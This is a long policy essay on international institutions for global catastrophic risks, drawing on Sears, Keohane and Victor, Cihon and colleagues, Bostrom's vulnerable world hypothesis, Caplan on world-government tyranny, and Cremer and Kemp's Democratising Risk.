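Most of these games treat the players as equals, but Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three members of each group had to pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players who had kept their money went on paying much less once they were free to choose. Groups did far better when players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer ones could promise to make up the difference.

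Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players. This design seems closer to real negotiations than a game among six strangers with €40 each, because a minister also answers to other people. The most successful strategies were extortionate, meaning that players gave too little and left others to make up the shortfall.

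Officials may also give warnings less weight than students do. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* compared officials involved in the 2015 Paris climate summit with business students, and the officials gave climate model forecasts less weight. This is a problem for treaties on tail risks, which depend on governments believing a warning.

Governments, however, can do things that players in most of these games cannot. They can write binding treaties, restrict trade with outsiders, remember who cheated ten years ago and talk for months. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that letting players share their feelings and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on determined free-riders.

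### Weapons that make governments feel safe

Free-riders want the programme to succeed, but a government that sees a dangerous technology as its protection wants to keep it, even if other countries offer to pay for getting rid of it. The ozone fund could buy factories new equipment, but no fund can easily replace a nuclear deterrent. Suppose the large state in the invented example would gain $25 billion a year from a ban on some weapon but thinks the weapon provides $30 billion worth of security. It would refuse the ban even if joining cost it nothing.

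*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, explains how nuclear weapons became hard to give up. In 1945 leaders did not agree that the bomb threatened everybody, and President Truman was only half persuaded. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defence plans around the weapons.

The article also argues that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but far worse if they happen. That can look acceptable to whoever is in charge, because each generation gets most of the benefit and passes most of the risk on to later ones. If deterrence had a 0.5% chance of failing each year (another invented figure), a leader in office for eight years would face a 4% chance of disaster, but the chance over 200 years would be 63%.

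Ordinary voters do not seem to be making this calculation deliberately. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by the article's author, cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Nuclear war seemed distant to them, and they felt unable to do anything about it. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) adds that nuclear powers have psychological as well as strategic reasons for refusing to disarm.

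AI could follow the same path if armed forces come to rely on it before governments agree on how dangerous it is. The argument is more tentative for AI, because an AI system that reliably did what people wanted might remove the danger, whereas a nuclear arsenal is always dangerous.

### Sears on great-power rivalry

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why great powers so rarely treat threats to everyone as a common problem. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a tribute, collects summaries of this work. International relations scholars say that leaders "securitize" a problem when they persuade people that it threatens survival and justifies extraordinary measures. Sears asked when leaders do this for humanity and when they do it only for their own nation.

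Sears's dissertation compares three cases: attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide whether a threat is treated as a danger to humanity or to their own nations. Sears identified three influences on that decision: how stable the balance of power is, what powerful groups at home want, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these favour the national view, leaders fear their rivals more than the danger they share.

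The failure of the Baruch Plan after 1945 fits the idea that governments are less willing to join when they are unsure of the future balance of power. The American monopoly on the bomb was not going to last, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be confident about that balance. The biological weapons treaty fits too, but it also has a simpler explanation. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a huge nuclear arsenal, so it lost very little by signing.

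Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield sees a better example of great powers cooperating in the limits on missile defences agreed in 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Saying that great powers cooperate when they reach a consensus risks being circular. Sears's three influences help, but three cases are too few to show which matters most. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations unconvincing and look instead at how people understand the idea that humanity's time might run out.

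In another paper, Sears asked which of eight leading states could threaten humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China could. If so, reducing most of the danger from these hazards depends on an agreement among three governments. So few governments are easier to bring together, but any one of them could wreck the agreement by refusing to join. Sears did not consider engineered viruses, which a much smaller state could make.

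### Prospects in late 2026

Relations among those three governments are poor, and the United States has been leaving international bodies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement, both of which took effect a year later. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave 66 more organisations, including the climate convention, the IPCC and IPBES. Of the 66, 31 are connected to the UN. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

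Despite retreating from other international bodies, the United States has stayed in the IAEA, whose inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons. It seems most willing to keep paying for bodies that restrain other countries or that it largely runs, such as the asteroid network. A new body that assessed American AI companies or nuclear plans would fit neither description.

The UN is also short of money. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, down from $3.7 billion in 2025, and the cuts removed more than 2,000 posts. Members owed a record of nearly $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned in January 2026 that the organisation faced financial collapse. Under UN80, his cost-cutting programme, officials have proposed merging several agencies. It is a bad time to ask for a new agency, even if an office of ten people would cost far less than many existing UN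 programmes.

China presents itself as the UN's defender. In September 2025 Xi Jinping launched a Global Governance Initiative, whose first principle is the sovereign equality of states. China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Its record suggests that it prefers international bodies that advise and share technology to those that inspect. It voted for the nuclear war panel, but resisted a faster IPCC timetable and voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

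Developing countries disagree with one another. Bangladesh and a group of African states wanted a pandemic panel, while Kenya and India were among those resisting the faster climate timetable. Developing countries commonly complain that they suffer most from dangers they did little to create. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), the marine scientist David Obura, who chairs IPBES, adds that richer countries have used up poorer countries' fair share of the carbon budget. The same report says that most countries have had almost no voice in nuclear diplomacy.

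These governments would probably expect money, technology or real influence in return for joining a new body. The WHO pandemic agreement is built on such an exchange, in which countries share samples of dangerous germs and drug companies that use them set aside some of their vaccines. Even a fairly obvious bargain like this can be hard to reach, and governments left the detailed terms to a later annex because they couldn't settle them in time.

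No one knows what the next Secretary-General will want. On 4 December 2026 the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on the 31st (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal vote by 11 to 4 (Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). But a single permanent member can block a candidate, and two had opposed her in October (Massoud, *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote*, 2026). The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026).

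Two other candidates outlined their priorities in August. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Olara Otunnu of Uganda put current wars first and also promised to deal with the UN's finances and use the opportunities of AI. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian diplomat, spoke of peacemaking, Security Council reform, debt and human dignity in the age of AI. Neither seems to have offered a plan for extreme risks as a whole. Because the five permanent members can veto any candidate, one who promised to police their weapons or AI companies would have little chance of getting the job.

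### What the polls say

The public appears far keener on such bodies than governments are. A 2017 survey for the Global Challenges Foundation covered more than 8,000 people in eight countries, including the United States, China and India. About 70% favoured considering a new global organisation with the power to enforce its decisions on global risks. Nearly 60% were prepared for their own country to give up some sovereignty to make it work.

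These figures deserve a good deal of caution, because the foundation campaigns for stronger global governance and the survey predates Covid-19. It is also easier to support a hypothetical organisation than one that has closed factories, raised taxes or overruled parliaments. The eight countries included Britain, which had voted the year before to leave the European Union, largely because of arguments over sovereignty. The poll suggests that voters don't reject the idea outright, but it is very weak evidence of whether they would defend a particular treaty once opponents attacked it.

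### Does it take a disaster?

Ord hopes that a crisis could produce the strong institution that governments won't create now. A stronger claim is that only a disaster will lead them to create it, and the historical record is mixed.

| Event | Was there a disaster first? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | Yes | Failed to agree on international control |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A near miss | Set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year |
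| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months |
| Ozone depletion, 1987 | Measured damage, but no disaster | Agreed on binding cuts |
| Asteroid network, 2013 | No; the plan came before Chelyabinsk | Approved a warning system |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Yes | Negotiated a pandemic agreement but dropped the expert panel |
| UN panel on AI, 2025 | No | Created a panel with no power over states |

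A disaster is not enough to make governments join an international body. *Stillborn Leviathan* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear weapons and world government, describes how support for a world government surged after the atomic bombings, under the slogan "one world or none". The Cold War soon stalled the movement. During Covid-19, governments competed for vaccines.

A serious scare isn't strictly necessary for agreement, since governments agreed on ozone, asteroids and the AI panel without one. However, the asteroid network and the AI panel required very little of powerful states, and the solutions for ozone were unusually cheap. In the cases in the table, governments never gave up something they valued highly until they had been badly frightened. A scare may well be necessary before they agree to a body with real power over weapons or AI.

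Preparation also seems to matter. Governments could agree on treaties quickly after Chernobyl partly because negotiators worked from guidelines the IAEA had already published on reporting accidents and helping affected countries. Even the Soviet Union signed, though it had kept quiet about the accident for two days. No comparable text exists for extreme risks as a whole, so if a shock came tomorrow, governments would have to start from something like Wilson's outline.

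## One body for all hazards or a body for each

Anyone drafting a proposal would have to decide early whether to create one body for every extreme risk or a separate institution for each hazard. Governments have tried both approaches in other fields. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of the rules of international trade, while hundreds of separate treaties cover different environmental problems.

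### What one body could do better

The staff of an asteroid office have no reason to ask whether their next million dollars would do more good at a volcano observatory. Someone has to compare the two hazards to notice, as Rhodes and Kemp did, that governments are better prepared for asteroids even though super-eruptions are far more frequent.

Baum and Barrett wanted to put all the risks into one study partly for this reason. RAND (2024) did so for the US government under a 2022 law, with different specialists assessing each of six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and super-volcanoes. But comparisons between risks are weakest for new technologies, because nobody can work out the frequency of an AI catastrophe from past events.

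A single body might also notice when hazards affect each other. *How to save the world*, a 2025 handbook from the European Leadership Network by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, maps dozens of these links. For example, an AI system could mistake something harmless for an incoming nuclear attack, and a country that builds reactors to cut its emissions could use them to hide a weapons programme. The map gives no probabilities, so it is hard to tell which links deserve attention.

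In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the ozone treaty to show what can go wrong when no central authority settles conflicts between treaties. The ozone treaty encouraged the use of CFC substitutes that also warm the climate.

But the Montreal Protocol also supports the case for separate bodies. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) cites studies that found it had done much more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. CFCs trap heat as well as damaging the ozone layer, so phasing them out helped the climate. If one body had handled both problems, the CFC cuts might have had to wait for a deal on coal and oil.

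Unknown risks would naturally fall to an all-hazards body, since no other body's mandate covers them. It could draw on existing disease surveillance, which Rhodes and Kemp note might detect the health effects of a new danger before anyone had identified its source. They think general preparedness should have higher priority than detection because it would also help with known risks.

### One food plan for three disasters

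Food is the best example of shared preparation. Soot from cities burning after a nuclear war, gases from a super-eruption and debris from a large asteroid impact could all block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In each case governments would need grain reserves, crops that tolerate cold, and an agreement to keep trading food.

Suppose a plan of this kind would save 500 million lives in any of the three disasters. The table shows how many lives it would save in an average year. The 500 million figure and the chance of a nuclear war that causes such cooling are invented. The other two chances come from Rhodes and Kemp's frequencies, assuming a large asteroid impact happens once every 300,000 years.

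| Cause | Chance per year | Average lives saved per year | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | Arms control, diplomacy, safer command systems |
| Super-eruption | 1 in 17,000 | About 29,000 | No known method |
| Large asteroid | 1 in 300,000 | About 1,700 | Finding the asteroid and deflecting it |

If each agency judged the plan only by its own hazard, an asteroid agency would count about 0.3% of the benefit, a volcano agency about 6%, and a nuclear agency nearly all of it. But Rhodes and Kemp found that nuclear agreements focus on prevention and largely ignore the aftermath. All three agencies could therefore leave the plan to someone else.

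Combining the hazards may also make the plan more acceptable to governments. Some would refuse to plan for the aftermath of a nuclear war, perhaps because they think planning makes such a war look survivable. They could still approve the plan as preparation for volcanic eruptions, and 29,000 lives a year would justify a good deal of spending.

The plan would have to differ among the three hazards. A nuclear war would also wreck ports and stop trade between enemies, while a super-eruption would leave most governments and factories working. Astronomers might see a large asteroid coming decades ahead, leaving time to fill the stores. The plan would also depend on the size of the war. Kinninmont and colleagues cite a 2022 study that put deaths at 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan and 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

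Still, much of the research on crops, storage and trade would be the same for different hazards. Countries need one another's agreement to keep food moving across borders, but they can do much of this planning without an international body. In New Zealand, for example, the public health research centre PHCC has argued that a government briefing on long-term hazards must cover global catastrophic risks and link them to measures that would make the country more resilient.

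### Why separate bodies often work better

Preventing disasters from asteroids, nuclear weapons and volcanoes requires astronomers, arms control experts and volcanologists, who cannot do one another's work. A single agency would still have to hire all of them, and its director might understand only one of the three fields.

Separate bodies also have clearer duties. The head of a volcano agency could not answer a complaint about neglected volcanoes by pointing to good work on AI, as the head of an all-hazards agency could.

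Each hazard also has its own group of willing countries. The group of space agencies that plans asteroid missions needed only about 20 members, because few countries have spacecraft. A single body for all hazards would probably need nearly every state, and Cihon and colleagues warn that wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement limited its legal duties so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew.

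A dispute over one hazard could also delay work on the others. For years, members of the UN climate convention had no formal voting procedure, because adopting one required unanimity and oil exporters refused to agree. If a single body had covered all hazards under the same rule, those countries could have delayed work on pandemics too.

Recent American policy is another reason for caution about creating a single body. The United States has left some international bodies but still supports others, including the IAEA and the asteroid network. If one organisation did all this work, the United States would have had to leave all of it or none. It might have stayed for the asteroid work, but relying on that would be very risky.

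### What happens when institutions become monopolies

Robert Keohane and David Victor, both political scientists, studied why governments had failed to build a single system for climate change. What existed was a regime complex, which they define more narrowly than Rhodes and Kemp do, as a loosely connected set of institutions with no overall hierarchy. They give three reasons for it:

- Climate change consists of several different problems, which need different solutions.
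- Countries with similar interests form small clubs and want to keep the benefits for members.
- Governments that act early build institutions to suit themselves and then resist starting again, as the European Union did with emissions trading.

They expect one comprehensive institution only where nearly all the most powerful states want much the same thing across a whole field. Extreme risks do not fit that description well, because the great powers have similar interests on asteroids but very different ones on nuclear weapons and AI.

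Keohane and Victor also warn that a single institution becomes a monopoly, which is hard to repair or replace. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in rich countries could buy credits for emissions cuts in poorer ones and count them towards their own targets. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent real cuts. Reform was slow, and there was little chance to find out whether rival schemes would work better. Kazakhstan spent over a decade trying to join the group of countries with emissions targets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

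Scattered institutions can contradict one another or become deadlocked, and Keohane and Victor do not claim that they are ideal. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Keohane (2010) accepted that the best possible comprehensive system would be better, but called regime complexes "the best we can do under present political circumstances".

A useful way to judge proposals is to compare the existing bodies with a single body that governments would actually accept, not with a perfect one. The scattered approach has not done well on climate, though. Global emissions have continued to rise since 2010, and nobody can say whether a single system would have done better.

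### Authority, speed, forum shopping and capture

Cihon and colleagues used the history of other fields to examine whether AI needed a central institution. Their best example of central authority is the WTO. Governments fear its trade rules so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether, which shows that a central body can become powerful enough to get in the way of others. The ozone treaty did rely on trade restrictions, but its members agreed on them before the WTO opened in 1995.

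Large institutions can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. But both negotiations took place within the same trade system, so the difference is probably due more to the number of countries and subjects than to centralisation.

Separate bodies let governments take an issue to whichever one is most likely to give them what they want, a tactic researchers call forum shopping. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the objections of poorer ones. But campaigners and sympathetic governments used the same tactic when progress on landmines stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, starting separate talks that produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the mines. The United States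 has led most of the successful cases, so the tactic usually favours powerful countries.

Under either arrangement, a company or government could capture an institution, bending it to its own interests. Lobbying a single body costs less than lobbying several. But having many bodies favors those who can afford to send people to every meeting, which for AI would mean the largest companies and richest states.

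A central body can fail badly. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. Separation protects less than this suggests, because the bodies often depend on the same governments for money. The American withdrawals and the UN's cash shortage affect many of them at once.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Meanwhile, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing AI bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. Since then, governments have created the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue, which fill one gap but do not cover AI in nuclear command.

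### Who wants what now

Hardly anyone in the current debate wants a single agency to manage every hazard. Kinninmont and colleagues come close to endorsing a cross-cutting body in principle, noting that none exists for existential threats and calling a comprehensive approach logical. But they expect a patchwork of overlapping initiatives, with rival groups of countries competing to set the rules. They cite a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI that Russia and China did not sign, and the BRICS countries' plans for their own AI initiative.

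The handbook also recommends "compartmentalisation", which means making progress on one problem while governments are fighting over another. This would be harder in an all-hazards body, where every dispute would involve the same delegates. But the handbook's call for more work on the links between risks favours such a body. Light coordination is probably the only way to follow both recommendations.

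Global Shield is the organisation most openly committed to covering every hazard. It seeks policies on all forms of global catastrophic risk, according to *Global Shield*, its profile on the charity jobs site Idealist. Founders Pledge helped launch it with a $550,000 grant. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.32 million over two years and said the work would begin in the United States and Australia.

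Global Shield also lobbies NATO, whose members promise under Article 3 of their treaty to maintain their ability to resist attack. RUSI's *Jobe Solomon*, a short biography of the group's NATO policy director, describes a campaign to turn those commitments into enforceable standards. None of this requires a new global body. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, similarly objects to policies that deal with one risk at a time and so miss measures that would help with several. A government can accept that argument without reorganizing any international agency.

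The Global Challenges Foundation remains more ambitious. In *A system under stress*, the conclusion to the foundation's 2026 report on global risks, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape say that fragmented institutions leave humanity exposed, and call for a more adaptive system that anticipates dangers. This could mean anything from better meetings to a new agency.

### Three designs in between

A small unit could coordinate the existing agencies without replacing them. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, told the European Leadership Network that she spent a lot of time introducing officials in one department to officials in another. For example, the Welsh government planned to build low-carbon homes but needed its skills department to train people to build them.

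The UN Environment Programme shows the risk of this design. It is supposed to coordinate environmental treaties, but when two treaties conflict, neither is bound by its decisions. A unit for extreme risks would need at least the right to ask agencies for their plans and publish any gaps. *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Abbott, 2013) suggests that leading organisations could do more to connect institutions, support weak ones and encourage new ones to fill gaps.

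Existing panels could also write joint reports, as the climate and biodiversity panels did in 2021 with a workshop report. The nuclear panel's work on harvests could be the basis for a similar report on volcanoes and asteroids, if its members and volcano specialists wrote it before the panel's mandate ends. Joint reports are cheap and quick to produce, but they cannot cover a subject that all the panels' mandates exclude, such as AI in nuclear command.

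Bressler and Alstott propose the third design, a single panel with separate task forces. RAND's report shows that specialists on different hazards can produce a single study. An international panel would be harder to run because the same delegates would vote on every topic, and a dispute about nuclear weapons could easily affect the vote on volcanoes. Giving each task force its own budget and letting it publish without a vote would reduce this risk, though governments might then take the reports less seriously.

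### Which jobs to join

| Job | Better joined or separate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing risks | Joined | Specialists on one hazard cannot rank the others |
| Looking for unknown risks | Joined, using many sources | No existing agency has the job |
| Planning for food after a disaster | Mostly joined | Several hazards destroy harvests in similar ways |
| Preventing disasters | Separate | The methods have little in common |
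| Inspecting and enforcing | Separate | Skills, legal powers and willing countries differ |
| Managing an emergency | Separate, with shared plans | Agencies need practice with their own hazard |

The work that benefits from covering all hazards together mainly produces information and plans, which governments can share without giving up much. Climate institutions follow the same pattern. Keohane and Victor found climate rules and money scattered among many bodies, but nearly every government belonged to the IPCC. Several governments still produced their own assessments, such as Britain's Stern Review of the economics of climate change. An all-hazards assessment would also need competing assessments, because an error in its ranking of hazards could mislead every country at once.

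The case for separate bodies is clearest for inspection. A joint inspectorate for laboratories, reactors and data centres would save some money on offices, but it would put a lot of power in one organisation, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out of its data centres would have a reason to oppose the whole organisation.

Some dangers, such as the use of AI in nuclear command, will still not fit within any one agency's remit. The nine nuclear-armed states could agree on a narrow rule that people must make any decision to launch. This would not require merging institutions or getting other countries to sign.

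## The danger of concentrating power in a global body

The case for giving a global body real power over weapons and laboratories would be strongest if some future technology let a few people destroy civilisation. Nick Bostrom examined that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it could not be un-invented.

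Nuclear weapons are dangerous but do not by default destroy the civilization that invents them, largely because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

### The case for central authority

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

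- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the worst crimes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom describes four ways it could happen.

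| Danger | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
| Many people each do a little harm | Warming of 15–20 °C instead of 3 °C | Global governance, with ordinary regulation |
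| An experiment has a hidden danger | An accelerator accident that destroys the Earth | More caution, but only if everyone is careful |

Preventive policing means catching people before they act. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

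Policing within each country would not be enough if one careless state could release a deadly virus that spread to the rest. Some authority would have to make every state do its part.

Bostrom stops well short of proposing a world police state. The paper leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that nobody should be confident it is false. It says that surveillance and global governance would protect against many dangers, but does not judge whether they would be worth having overall, and it says almost nothing about their drawbacks on the grounds that these are well known. Its practical suggestions are much milder, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

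Bostrom argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because a blogger might explain how to turn a laboratory's result into a weapon a week after it is published, while governments can take decades to reach an agreement. One option is to build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

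In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to the idea, Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. One participant in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. Bostrom's framework also treats a vulnerability as closed once an affordable defence exists, so the disagreement is about whether the defence would arrive in time.

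### Caplan's argument about tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be a worse danger than the ones it was meant to prevent. In his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he starts from the fact that totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Some lost wars, and others softened when a leader died and the successors, who had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier, no longer believed in the system.

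A regime that cuts off contact with other countries, as North Korea has, falls behind them. A totalitarian world government, however, could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it, and its officials would have nothing to compare it with.

Caplan put numbers on the chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000.

| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
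| Everything known in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Together, these figures imply at most about a 20% chance that the number of countries falls to one. Caplan admits that the figures are guesses.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it later decayed, no free country would remain outside it.

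Caplan also concedes that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed. Caplan's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the other risks must be to justify accepting that chance. Suppose lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, and a world government would halve the yearly risk of extinction. The table shows the chance of surviving 1,000 years multiplied by the chance of avoiding tyranny.

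| Yearly extinction risk without a world government | Good outcome with separate states | Good outcome with a world government |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 71% |

World government is the better choice at the higher risk of extinction but a bad one at the lower risk, even if it removed that risk completely, because the 25% chance of tyranny would remain. Two people could therefore accept every step of Caplan's argument and still disagree about world government because they disagree about how dangerous the world already is.

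*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than 5% because most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Caplan's estimate covers any regime that lasts 1,000 years. The page quotes Toby Ord's stricter definition, under which a regime is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. Otherwise, Ord calls the period a dark age. 80,000 Hours also thinks some extra global unity could help with catastrophic risks, but is unsure how to weigh that benefit against the danger.

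Caplan was not very worried either. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking the chapter too seriously.

### Does this apply to a panel or an office?

Caplan's argument works only if no free country remains outside the world government. A scientific panel cannot tax anyone, arrest anyone or stop a member from leaving. The IPCC, for example, could not prevent the United States from leaving. An office that coordinates UN agencies is no more threatening, and a more realistic worry is that it would give false reassurance. A panel could still do harm by exaggerating a danger, because a government might use its report to justify emergency powers at home.

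Inspection agencies have more power, but the IAEA's trouble in Iran shows that they are a long way from governing anyone.

Caplan answers that a modest agency could grow. Governments might tire of separate environmental treaties, sign one that covered everything and use economic pressure on countries that stayed out. A global environmental agency, which Posner wanted, would then run much of its members' domestic policy and might eventually become a political union. Caplan points to the European Union, which grew out of an economic community.

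That has happened once, in Europe, and Britain was able to leave. The ozone treaty is a closer test because it used trade pressure on countries outside it, and every country joined. Nearly 40 years later, its secretariat shows no sign of becoming a government.

Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies deserves more suspicion, since a majority could extend it to new technologies against a member's wishes. But the argument applies fully only to a body that could keep its members from leaving and that either had its own armed force or controlled a technology nobody could resist. The system Bostrom imagines might well fit that description, and so might an agency that alone controlled the most powerful AI.

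### "Democratising Risk"

A global body could misuse the fear of extinction without ruling the world. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that research on existential risk could itself make the world more dangerous. Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. She and Kemp republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

Cremer and Kemp object first to the definitions of existential risk. Bostrom and Ord define it partly by the loss of humanity's future potential, but people disagree about what that potential is. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

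Cremer and Kemp's second complaint is that researchers often rank hazards that might kill everyone directly, such as AI, above "risk factors" that make other disasters worse. They say this rewards speculation, because it is easier to imagine a complete path to extinction for a technology that doesn't exist yet. They would assess each process by how much it adds to the overall danger, including through weak infrastructure and bad responses. Kemp and other colleagues later applied this approach to climate change in *Climate Endgame*.

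This correction is useful, but assessors still need to speculate. A new technology has no track record, so assessors who gave more weight to hazards with plenty of data would tend to notice it late.

Very large estimates of future lives make the political problem worse, because someone who took them literally could use them to excuse almost anything. The paper cites an estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

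Cremer and Kemp expect governments to respond to such fears with what they call the "Stomp Reflex", using emergency powers to tighten their own control. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. The danger of nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. The study is weaker evidence against emergency powers than it sounds, because badly prepared governments may both use more of them and lose more lives.

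Calls for emergency powers already appear in AI policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of international mechanisms that can start quickly in an emergency as one of the main gaps in dealing with major AI risks.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's support for mass surveillance when they call it his "preferred solution". But they are right that his summary for policymakers says a general defence against black balls would need real-time surveillance worldwide. A minister might read only that summary. Cremer and Kemp also ask why researchers so rarely propose banning dangerous technologies. Bostrom supports holding back particular ones, but considers a general halt unrealistic and extremely costly.

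Cremer and Kemp's remedy is democracy that goes beyond elections. Ordinary people with varied backgrounds would discuss policies in assemblies and have to approve them before governments adopted them. Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts, and that voters rarely accept policies that might kill them. Kemp's later book, *Goliath's Curse*, goes further and proposes that randomly chosen citizens should make national policy and oversee companies. According to El Podcast, Kemp's work links concentrated wealth, surveillance and arms races to a higher risk of global catastrophe.

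Some readers replied that independent central banks seem to do better than elected politicians would. Assemblies also consist of living people, who may care as little about future generations as elected governments do. The proposal seems strongest on questions of value, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, and weakest on technical ones, such as how likely a virus is to escape.

### Sovereignty, and who writes the rules

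Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who defended international inspections by asking whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a world government might impose large burdens for small gains.

Wright's question also assumes that somebody has the right to make the choice for everyone. Bostrom writes that if one malicious person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. That argument is sound if the danger is real, but an outside body that forced the state to monitor its citizens would be overruling a lawful decision by the country's voters, who could not remove that body from power.

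*Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related argument without appealing to nationalism. People can leave a badly run country, but nobody could leave a world government. This protection is already limited because most people cannot easily emigrate, but it matters a great deal to refugees. The paper adds that voters would know even less about a world government than they do about their own national governments. An assembly would partly address this problem because its members would have time to study a question.

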